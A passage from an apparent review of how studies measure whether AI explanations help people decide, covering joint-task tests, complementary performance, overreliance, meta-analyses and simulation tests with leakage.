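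People in the study followed correct labels more often than wrong ones in every condition, which is some evidence that they could tell the two apart. But the difference was statistically significant in only two conditions, the one with the statement of 87% accuracy and the one with random highlights.

A placebo explanation has to be believable. Random highlights should match the real ones in number and colour, but people may still notice that the highlights make no sense. If the placebo makes people suspicious of the AI, the real explanation will look better than it is by comparison.

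This is harder to avoid with written explanations. Researchers could use the explanation of a different case as the placebo, but a loan officer might well notice if it mentioned debts the applicant didn't have. Choosing a case with similar facts would help, although its explanation may then be partly true of the first case too. *Quality Without Usefulness* tested a placebo for written explanations on language models instead of human readers. The explanations made the models more confident, but this effect came from the presence of text, not its content.

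Real explanations sometimes clearly beat placebos. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which people did significantly better on chess puzzles after explanations they could act on than after placebos. That test measured what people had learned about chess, so they couldn't do well just by agreeing with an AI.

### Why beating the unaided person is a weak result

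The best group in Lai and Tan's study beat unaided people by more than 23 points and was still 12 points below the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in other studies of explanations:

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews (Lai and Tan) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
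| Deceptive reviews (a later study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, the team did better than the person and worse than the AI. These teams would have done better if people had accepted every AI output. Beating the unaided person therefore shows only that people took some advice from an AI that does the task better than they do, and random highlights can also lead people to do that.

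The pattern also appears in a later study of lie detection. People working with an AI that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*.

Helping people do better than they would unaided can still matter where law or ethics requires a human decision, which is how Lai and Tan justify their study. But if accuracy is the only goal, the explanation also has to improve accuracy more than telling people to follow the AI would.

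When the AI is much more accurate, people may also have little to contribute, because they get most of its hard cases wrong too. Suppose that a person and an AI each give an answer, and a perfect referee picks the right one whenever they disagree. The highest accuracy the team can reach this way is

ceiling = 1 − P(both are wrong)

If a person and a model are each wrong on 8 of 50 cases, the ceiling on their joint accuracy is 84% when they fail on the same 8 cases and 100% when they share no failures. A person and a model with equal accuracy can therefore achieve complementary performance only if their mistakes differ. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from a pilot study in which people work alone.

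### Matching the AI's accuracy to people's

Bansal and colleagues designed their study to leave such room. It had 1,626 participants, around 100 per condition, and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

They set up the study in four steps:

1. Measure unaided accuracy in a pilot study. It was 87% for beer reviews, 85% for book reviews and 67% for LSAT questions.
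2. Choose cases on which the AI has similar accuracy. For each type of review, the researchers picked 50 clear examples, of which the AI got 84% right. It got 65% of the 20 LSAT questions right.
3. Calibrate the confidence. Among outputs with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. The original confidences for the reviews didn't have this property, so the researchers adjusted them using separate data.
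4. Set the pay so that copying the AI doesn't earn the most.

For reviews, participants earned 5 cents per right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or $1 for accuracy above 95%. Someone who copied the AI on all 50 reviews would get 42 right and earn $2.10, while someone who got 48 right would earn $3.40. The bonuses discouraged copying less well for the LSAT questions, where they started at 30%, 50% and 85%, because copying the AI was enough to earn the middle bonus, though not the top one.

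All the teams saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's label, chosen with LIME for the reviews. Others saw highlights for both labels, or an adaptive version that added highlights for the second label only when the AI's confidence was low. For other groups, one of the researchers chose convincing phrases by hand.

The LSAT explanations were short arguments based on a preparation book. The book had no arguments for wrong answers, so the researchers wrote some in the same style. All the explanations justified an answer without describing how the model had reached it, so they can be used to test whether a well-written argument for an answer helps people, but not whether a description of the model's reasoning does.

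The main results for beer reviews were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Team with confidence | 89% |
| Team with confidence and explanation | 88% |

The explanation here is the set of highlights for the AI's label. Both teams beat the person alone and the AI alone, which is complementary performance, but the explanation added no further gain. In all three tasks, no kind of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone. In a reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimate that these beer highlights had an effect of −1 point, with an interval from −2 to 0. The study was therefore large enough to show that a useful gain on this task is unlikely.

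The average combines two opposite effects. Compared with showing confidence alone, adding highlights for the AI's label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 point on those would cancel a loss of about 5 points on the other 8. The LSAT task showed the same split, but for book reviews the highlights raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

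Showing the AI's confidence also left little for an explanation to add. When the researchers split the beer reviews at the median confidence, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 in the upper half and 18 of the 25 in the lower half. Someone who copied the AI in the upper half, ignored it in the lower half and got 82% of the lower half right would average 44.5 right answers out of 50. That is 89%, the same as the team that saw the AI's confidence. The low-confidence reviews were probably harder for people as well, so real participants may have needed some help from the AI there. But this simple rule could explain most of the team's accuracy, and some participants reported using a similar one.

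This result doesn't rule out that better explanations, or explanations used on more suitable tasks, would help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from a newer language model's explanations of LSAT answers, with 20 people in each group.

### Whether people answer before seeing the AI

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In many other studies, participants answer first, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this arrangement, known as the judge-advisor system, because comparing the two answers shows how much the advice influenced each person. When participants answer only once, those who agree with the AI may have followed its advice or reached the same answer independently.

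But asking people for their own answer first also changes how they use the advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnoses first.

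The radiologists who diagnosed first changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. On findings where radiologists normally agree, diagnosing first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the others. All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

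The display also affected which findings radiologists marked. A red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20% of findings with confidence just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Among those who made their own diagnosis first, the shares were 25% and 40%. Confidence hardly differed between the two sides of the cut-off, so the triangle probably caused much of the jump. A test of explanations should therefore show every group the same warning marks.

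Cohen and colleagues used three stages to separate the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, could change their answer after seeing the prediction, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed with the prediction, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

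The stages make good use of a small sample, but they may understate the effect of an explanation. Participants had already answered twice before they saw it, and people are often slow to change an answer they have settled on. Giving a separate group the prediction and explanation together would avoid this problem. If a bank plans to show its officers the classifier's output as soon as they open a file, the study should do the same.

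### Feedback, practice and time

Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they were right. Feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI, and it can change how they approach the task. One participant stopped using the AI's advice on book reviews after it led to two wrong answers. Another, judging beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time.

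Everyone in a given task also saw the cases in the same order, so an early mistake by the AI would have affected all participants at the same point. Shuffling the cases for each person, as Fogliato and colleagues did, prevents a single unusual order from skewing the result.

A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. A study with immediate feedback could therefore overstate how well officers would learn to use the classifier. Lai and Tan gave the right answers only during practice, which is closer to the officer's situation. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) also used practice to teach people about the AI, by showing them its prediction after they tried each case.

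Time limits can also affect how much people rely on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists working without time pressure gave their own first estimates a weight of 0.57 in their final assessments and the AI's advice a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. A study that gives people unlimited time could therefore underestimate how much they would rely on the AI in a busy office. But a strict limit can penalise long explanations, because people may not finish reading them.

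### Choosing the cases, and what matching costs

If a classifier is right 98% of the time, someone who judges 50 random files will see about one mistake. Researchers therefore often include more mistakes than people would normally see. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Cohen and colleagues used six right and four wrong in their later experiments. *Deciding Fast and Slow* added "probe trials", in which the AI was wrong but participants knew enough to correct it.

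Palod and colleagues also guarded against results that depended on a few particular problems. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which allowed a direct comparison between groups, and the other four came at random from a larger set.

Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they recruited high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Participants judged only whether the AI's answer was right. This isolates the explanation's effect on trust but reveals less about complementary performance, because participants who can't solve a problem have little to add when they reject the AI's answer.

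Matching the AI's accuracy to people's makes a study less realistic, and may involve leaving out cases that matter in practice. Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews with a clear right answer, which they needed for scoring, but unclear cases may be where people most want an explanation. Matching is also approximate. Unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews right in the pilot study but 82% in the final one. Accuracy also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 9 points in the final study, so the AI was a much better judge than some participants and a worse one than others.

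Adding mistakes can also make the model's confidence scores misleading. Suppose the loan classifier gives 1,000 files a confidence of 0.9 and is right about 900 of them. If researchers select 50 of the right outputs and 50 of the wrong ones, outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are now right only half the time. Officers who trust the score will do badly, and an explanation will look more useful by comparison than it would at the bank. Researchers can prevent this by recalibrating the confidence for the selected cases.

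The mix of cases can even decide which display comes out best. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment on visual puzzles, the results for two of the displays were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI 60% accurate | Overall, if AI were 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 80.8% |
| Probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 73.9% |

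The last column is a calculation from the first two:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

where p is the AI's accuracy. The probabilities do better in the experiment, but the explanation would do better whenever the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. These figures only illustrate the problem. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, and the two displays came from different AI models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

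The formula also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which is doubtful. Someone who sees the AI fail on four puzzles out of ten will probably check it more carefully than someone who sees it fail once in twenty. Researchers can test this by adding a group that works with the AI at its natural accuracy and comparing how often each group follows the AI.

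## Scoring joint performance and reading the results

An explanation can change which decisions people get right without changing how many they get right. Suppose that loan officers judge 100 past applications and that the classifier is right about 80 of them. These results are invented:

| What officers see | Right when the classifier is right (80 files) | Right when the classifier is wrong (20 files) | Total right |
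|---|---|---|---|
| Output and confidence | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Output, confidence and explanation | 77 | 5 | 82 |

The officers with explanations overrode fewer correct outputs but caught only half as many of the classifier's mistakes. These changes cancel out in the total, so a study that reported only the total would find no effect. If the bank employs officers mainly to catch those mistakes, the explanations have made them half as useful.

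The totals match only because this classifier is right 80% of the time. If the success rates stayed the same, explanations would lower the total with a less accurate classifier and raise it with a more accurate one.

A total also counts all errors equally. Lending to someone who defaults may cost a bank far more than turning away someone who would have repaid, so researchers should record which kinds of mistakes people failed to correct.

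### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

A few simple measures separate these effects. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write A = 1 when the AI's answer is right and A = 0 when it is wrong. H does the same for the person's answer with a given kind of help. Then:

accuracy when the AI is right = P(H = 1 | A = 1)

accuracy when the AI is wrong = P(H = 1 | A = 0)

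opportunity = P(H = 1 and A = 0)

risk = P(H = 0 and A = 1)

oracle ceiling = P(A = 1) + opportunity

The two accuracies are shares of the cases that the AI got right or wrong, while opportunity, risk and the ceiling are shares of all cases. The oracle is the perfect referee from the previous section. For the loan officers, the measures are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
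| Accuracy when the classifier is right | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy when the classifier is wrong | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunity | 10% | 5% |
| Risk | 8% | 3% |
| Oracle ceiling | 90% | 85% |

The referee's accuracy exceeds the AI's by the opportunity and the person's by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of those amounts. In this example, that gain falls from 8 points to 3. The drop matters if a supervisor or an automatic rule later chooses between the officer's answer and the classifier's. If the officer's decision is final, the bank's accuracy is 82% either way.

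A simple calculation can show whether explanations helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the explanations only made officers adopt the classifier's output on a random share k of the files, and left their decisions on the rest unchanged. Then

accuracy when the classifier is right = k + (1 − k) × 0.90

accuracy when the classifier is wrong = (1 − k) × 0.50

With k = 0.5, these come to 95% and 25%, which nearly match the invented results. The officers could have done about as well by tossing a coin for each file and copying the classifier whenever it landed heads. An explanation that helps people discriminate should clearly beat this benchmark.

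Measuring overreliance also requires a baseline. The officers with explanations accepted 15 wrong outputs, but they might have misjudged some of those applications without any help. If officers working alone misjudge 8 of the same 20 applications, the classifier and its explanations account for a net 7 of the 15 errors. When a question has more than two possible answers, people can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so a study should count rejections and corrections separately.

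### Fewer corrections with more help

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to tasks that resemble overseeing an AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets on which both people and models made many mistakes. At least three people rated each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

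The study tested raters without help and with two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Claude Sonnet, in random order. Each answer came with a short rationale but not the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones.

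| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall human accuracy, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the model is right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Showing people candidate answers changed overall accuracy by at most 2 points, but their success on the items that the model got wrong fell by 14 to 16 points. The oracle ceiling is the share of items that either the person or the model gets right. Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and adding these to the items Sonnet got right gives a ceiling of 78.0%. The published figures imply that candidate answers lowered this ceiling to about 72%. With Gemini, the ceiling fell from 76.6% to about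 71%.

The subtasks may have helped raters tell right model answers from wrong ones a little, but the candidate answers apparently didn't, judging by the random-copying calculation. Copying Sonnet's answer on a random 44% of items would have produced the same fall in corrections as the candidate answers did. It would also have raised accuracy on the items Sonnet got right by about 10 points, more than the 7.3 that the candidate answers achieved. For the subtasks, copying Gemini's answer on a random 40% of items would have raised accuracy on the items Gemini got right by about 9 points, less than the 11.5 that the subtasks achieved. This comparison is rough, because Shi and colleagues scored raters against answers that the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice the raters saw.

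The loss of corrections affected unsafe plans, where oversight matters most. On unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the candidate that Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one in a dataset about lying models, and 16% in a dataset about people's preferences. The raters couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong candidate or its rationale must usually have seemed more convincing. The problem with the subtasks was that they often left people with nothing to do. In a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks.

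Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies over about a month, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Candidate answers and rationales always appeared together, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the rationales.

The models that gave the advice also had no web search, while the models used for scoring could search on two of the datasets. One of those datasets contained only factual questions, and candidate answers lowered human accuracy on it by 26.3 points. Some of the lost corrections may therefore reflect bad advice from a model that couldn't search, rather than people deferring to a model they should have doubted.

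Shi and colleagues describe two data-processing errors that nearly led to a wrong conclusion. Older responses had no label for the kind of help, so the software counted them as unaided. This gave the unaided group 7.26 responses per factual question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups, and the majority vote of a larger group is more accurate. If each person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and people err independently, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three people and 87% with seven. The extra votes raised the unaided group's score and made assistance look worse than it was.

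The other error made assistance look more helpful than it was. The software discarded answers that weren't in a strict format. This removed 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks, because the assisted form restricted what people could type. That difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. Anyone who scores a joint-task test should count the usable answers per case in every condition before comparing accuracy.

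Even a large opportunity to gain from combining human and model answers helps only if people can tell which answer to use. Shi and colleagues tested confidence-based rules for choosing between the two answers in 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence measure. On average, the best rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

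### Help on the cases the AI is unsure about

People have more to contribute on cases where the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help people with such cases, using the language model GPT-5-mini and questions that included graduate-level science, long documents and deception. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident.

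Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points when they were wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions.

Corrections at least didn't fall, whereas they did in the later study by Shi and colleagues. But people outscored the AI alone, which scored 37.7%, by the equivalent of less than one of the test's 122 questions. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either.

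*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of the parts of an AI's advice. People checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

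Showing people the search results and quotes, without the reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the quotes and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

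The quotes helped people answer the question for themselves. They aren't an explanation in the sense used here, because people saw no output for them to explain. When people also saw the AI's argument for its own verdict, they followed that verdict too often. A joint-task test can detect this difference if it includes a condition with the evidence but no output. A comparison between "prediction" and "prediction with explanation" would miss it.

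A display can avoid causing overreliance and still not help people. Two other displays, search results without selected quotes and a pair of opposing arguments, did no harm when the fact-checker was wrong but also didn't help when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

The benefit of the quotes is less certain than it looks. They were the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck 37% of the time. (They all shared one unaided group, so they weren't fully independent.)

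Jain and colleagues then combined people and the fact-checker by accepting its verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the majority verdict of several people otherwise. The combination was right 91.3% of the time with people who saw the quotes and 89.3% with unaided people, while the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. But the unaided people took part in an earlier round, and the pool of raters improved with practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a third. So some of the 2-point advantage of the quotes may come from practice.

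In that third round the quotes no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy. A result from people new to a task may not hold for loan officers who have done it for years.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that accounts for many of the failures. It argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that whether the explanation is faithful to the model is largely irrelevant.

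Their main example is a maze. The AI says whether there is a way through and, if it says yes, highlights the path. Finding a path through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can trace a highlighted one and see whether it runs into a wall. People can then accept the right answers quickly and spend their effort on the others. The check can confirm a "yes" but can't refute one, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one is faulty.

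Most explanations in earlier studies don't let people check whether the model's answer is correct. In a loan decision, a list that ranks postcode and missed payments as the top factors doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Nothing else in the file does either, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld's theory therefore predicts that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance in lending.

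They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed verification | 5 | All 5 |
| Didn't allow verification | 24 | 3, all of which also occurred with the AI's answers and confidence alone |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification after the results were known, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classified the written arguments for LSAT answers in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification, although a careful reader can check such an argument against the text. It would be a stronger test if, before the joint-task test was run, people rated how easily they could verify answers with each explanation.

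Guo and colleagues raise a different objection, that verifiability is associated with usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the true answer. A valid path through a maze does reveal it, so we can learn little from the maze about explanations that verify nothing but draw attention to something in the input, such as missed payments that an officer overlooked. Even if the theory correctly explains the successes, that doesn't show that verification is the only way to succeed.

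Whether people use an explanation also depends on the effort involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. A simplified version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × b > c

where p is the chance that the AI is right, b is the reward for a right answer and c is the effort of checking. (This assumes that checking always reveals the right answer.)

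Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 10 cents. Checking the AI's answer then gains 2 cents on average. If a person would pay 6 cents to avoid solving a hard maze but only 1 cent to avoid tracing a highlighted path, that person will check the answer when the path is highlighted and accept it unchecked when it isn't. If the maze is easy, the person might pay only 1 cent to avoid solving it, and would then check with or without the highlighted path. An explanation wouldn't be worth reading if the person would pay 4 cents to avoid the effort of understanding it.

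The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this account. On harder tasks, explanations reduced overreliance compared with predictions alone. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, and larger bonuses reduced it. In other studies, participants gave up some of their pay to use an AI with more understandable explanations. A study that uses an easy task, a dense explanation or flat pay may therefore find that explanations don't reduce overreliance, even if they would with higher stakes and a harder task.

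Cohen and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that an explanation can increase both kinds of success at once. They randomly assigned 80 university students to four groups. Each student answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which gave the right answer to six of them.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
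| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

When students saw the AI's explanations, the opportunity rose from 11% to 19% and the risk fell from 22.5% to 6.5%. Copying the AI more often can't produce this pattern, because it would have lowered students' accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. Students with these explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

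The expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' materials, helped much less. This suggests that the quality of the argument matters as well as the type of task. Someone can follow an argument about a logic question line by line and notice where it goes wrong. On visual puzzles, where the same researchers found no significant benefit from explanations, people would have to translate the words back into shapes before checking them.

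The result still needs a larger replication. Each group had 20 students and the AI was wrong on only four questions, so each group's correction rate is based on 80 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 20-point advantage in corrections would be about 5 to 35 points. The true uncertainty is greater because each student gave four of the answers and everyone answered the same four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying error.

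The study also had no group working without the AI. The students with explanations did better than the AI alone, but we can't tell whether this was complementary performance without knowing how they would have done unaided. The low score in the prediction-only group makes it unlikely that unaided students would have reached 72.5%.

### What the averages across studies can show

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

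Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, human-AI teams had an average g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average team would do better than about 74% of unaided people. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the teams' average g was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). People usually did better with the AI's help, but on average the teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

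Vaccaro and colleagues also used a regression to compare the average g of results where people saw an explanation with the average where they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, whether they compared teams with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. They suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to how people and AI divide the work.

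That advice goes further than the test supports. The regression compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations as random assignment within one experiment would. In the comparisons with the better of the human or AI alone, about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between results rather than sampling error, so an average is a poor guide to any particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the effect of explanations to depend on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

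Most of the results also measured performance with a single number. In the meta-analysis, the loan officers at the start of this section would count as a case where explanations had no effect, even though the explanations halved the number of corrections. And if Fok and Weld are right that few of the explanations studied let people verify an answer, we should expect a small average effect even if those few worked well.

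The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, with an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone, with an average g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

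In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ran a larger meta-analysis of studies with generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, teams gained significantly more over people alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002), which seems at first to reverse the earlier finding on explanations.

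Explanations can help a team outperform unaided people without helping anyone recognise a mistake. If the AI is more accurate than the people, the team gains whenever they follow it more often, and even random highlights can make them do that. The new analysis reports no such benefit from explanations when the team is compared with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, but it had far less data for that comparison because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone.

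Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they did not correct for the many study features they tested. Studies with explanations may also have used stronger models or different tasks. A meta-analysis of accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong could show whether explanations help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, but the original studies would have to publish both figures.

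## Imitation tests: predicting a classifier's outputs

Participants in an imitation test gain points by predicting the classifier's outputs, including mistakes that would lose a loan officer points if repeated in a joint-task test. Researchers can easily score the predictions by running the classifier on the same applications. But people can predict many outputs without learning anything about the classifier. They may judge for themselves whether an applicant will repay, or read the output off the explanation.

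### The two procedures

Hase and Bansal designed their tests to block these shortcuts. Applied to the loan classifier, their forward simulation test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 past applications, each with the true outcome and the classifier's output.
2. They predict the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new applications, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with an explanation of each output.
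4. They predict the outputs on the same new applications again, with no explanations on the screen.

The counterfactual simulation test has two rounds:

1. Participants see 16 or 32 applications, each with the true outcome, the classifier's output and an altered copy of the application. They predict the output on the altered copy.
2. They see the same applications and copies again, together with an explanation of the output on each original, and predict again.

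In both tests, the measured effect is the accuracy in the last round minus the accuracy in the first.

Hase and Bansal used a random search to make altered copies of records of people's incomes and excerpts from film reviews. For each income record, they made 10,000 copies with one to three random changes and picked one that gave the output they needed. For the reviews, they swapped a few words for others with similar uses. Some of the resulting sentences were odd, including one about a film "vibrant with devoid events". How well people predict a classifier's output for such a sentence may be weak evidence of how well they would do with real reviews.

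The tests have four controls. Participants never predict an output after seeing an explanation of it, they make a first set of predictions without explanations, they must answer every question, and the classifier is right on only half of the test inputs.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the original version of forward simulation, people see an explanation of the output they have to predict. Leakage occurs when the explanation reveals that output, as a LIME display does if it includes the predicted probability.

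Highlights can also leak the classifier's output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a trivial explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. People could soon learn this code and predict every output, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Less artificial methods may have the same problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution computed for the class a model predicted can leak that class, because it may leave out features that support other classes.

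*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people leaked, or gave away the answer, about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. To account for leakage, which it doesn't treat as a fault, the paper measures the explanations' effect separately on items where they leak and items where they don't, then averages the two effects with equal weight. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 20 points on 80 items where they leak and by 2 points on 20 items where they don't. The average gain across all items is 16.4 points, and the adjusted gain is 11. The paper uses a model to decide which explanations leak. In a human study, a separate group could instead try to predict the outputs from the explanations alone.

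Hase and Bansal avoid most of this problem by removing explanations from the forward test and, in the counterfactual test, explaining only outputs that participants already know. But when people can't see the explanations, their memory affects the result. Some students in the forward test said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured how much this can matter. Its 340 online participants predicted a classifier's outputs for wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a decision tree, which leads to an output through a series of thresholds, others from a list of weights, and others from both. Each explanation described the whole classifier, so it was the same for every case, and it appeared on screen in only some trials.

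| Explanation and task | On the screen | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Decision tree, wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People who learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. As a result, whether the explanations are hidden or visible can change which type looks better. People did better with weights than with trees on the wines when the explanations were hidden (72.3% against 63.9%), but better with trees than with weights on the mushrooms when the explanations were visible (78.7% against 65.6%). Researchers should therefore hide the explanations only if people will have to manage without them in practice, or if there is no other way to prevent leakage.

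The study had no group that learned without an explanation, so it compares the explanations only with each other. Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away another 300 people who failed questions about the display, so their results apply to people who can read a decision tree or a list of weights after a short tutorial, which many loan applicants may not be able to do.

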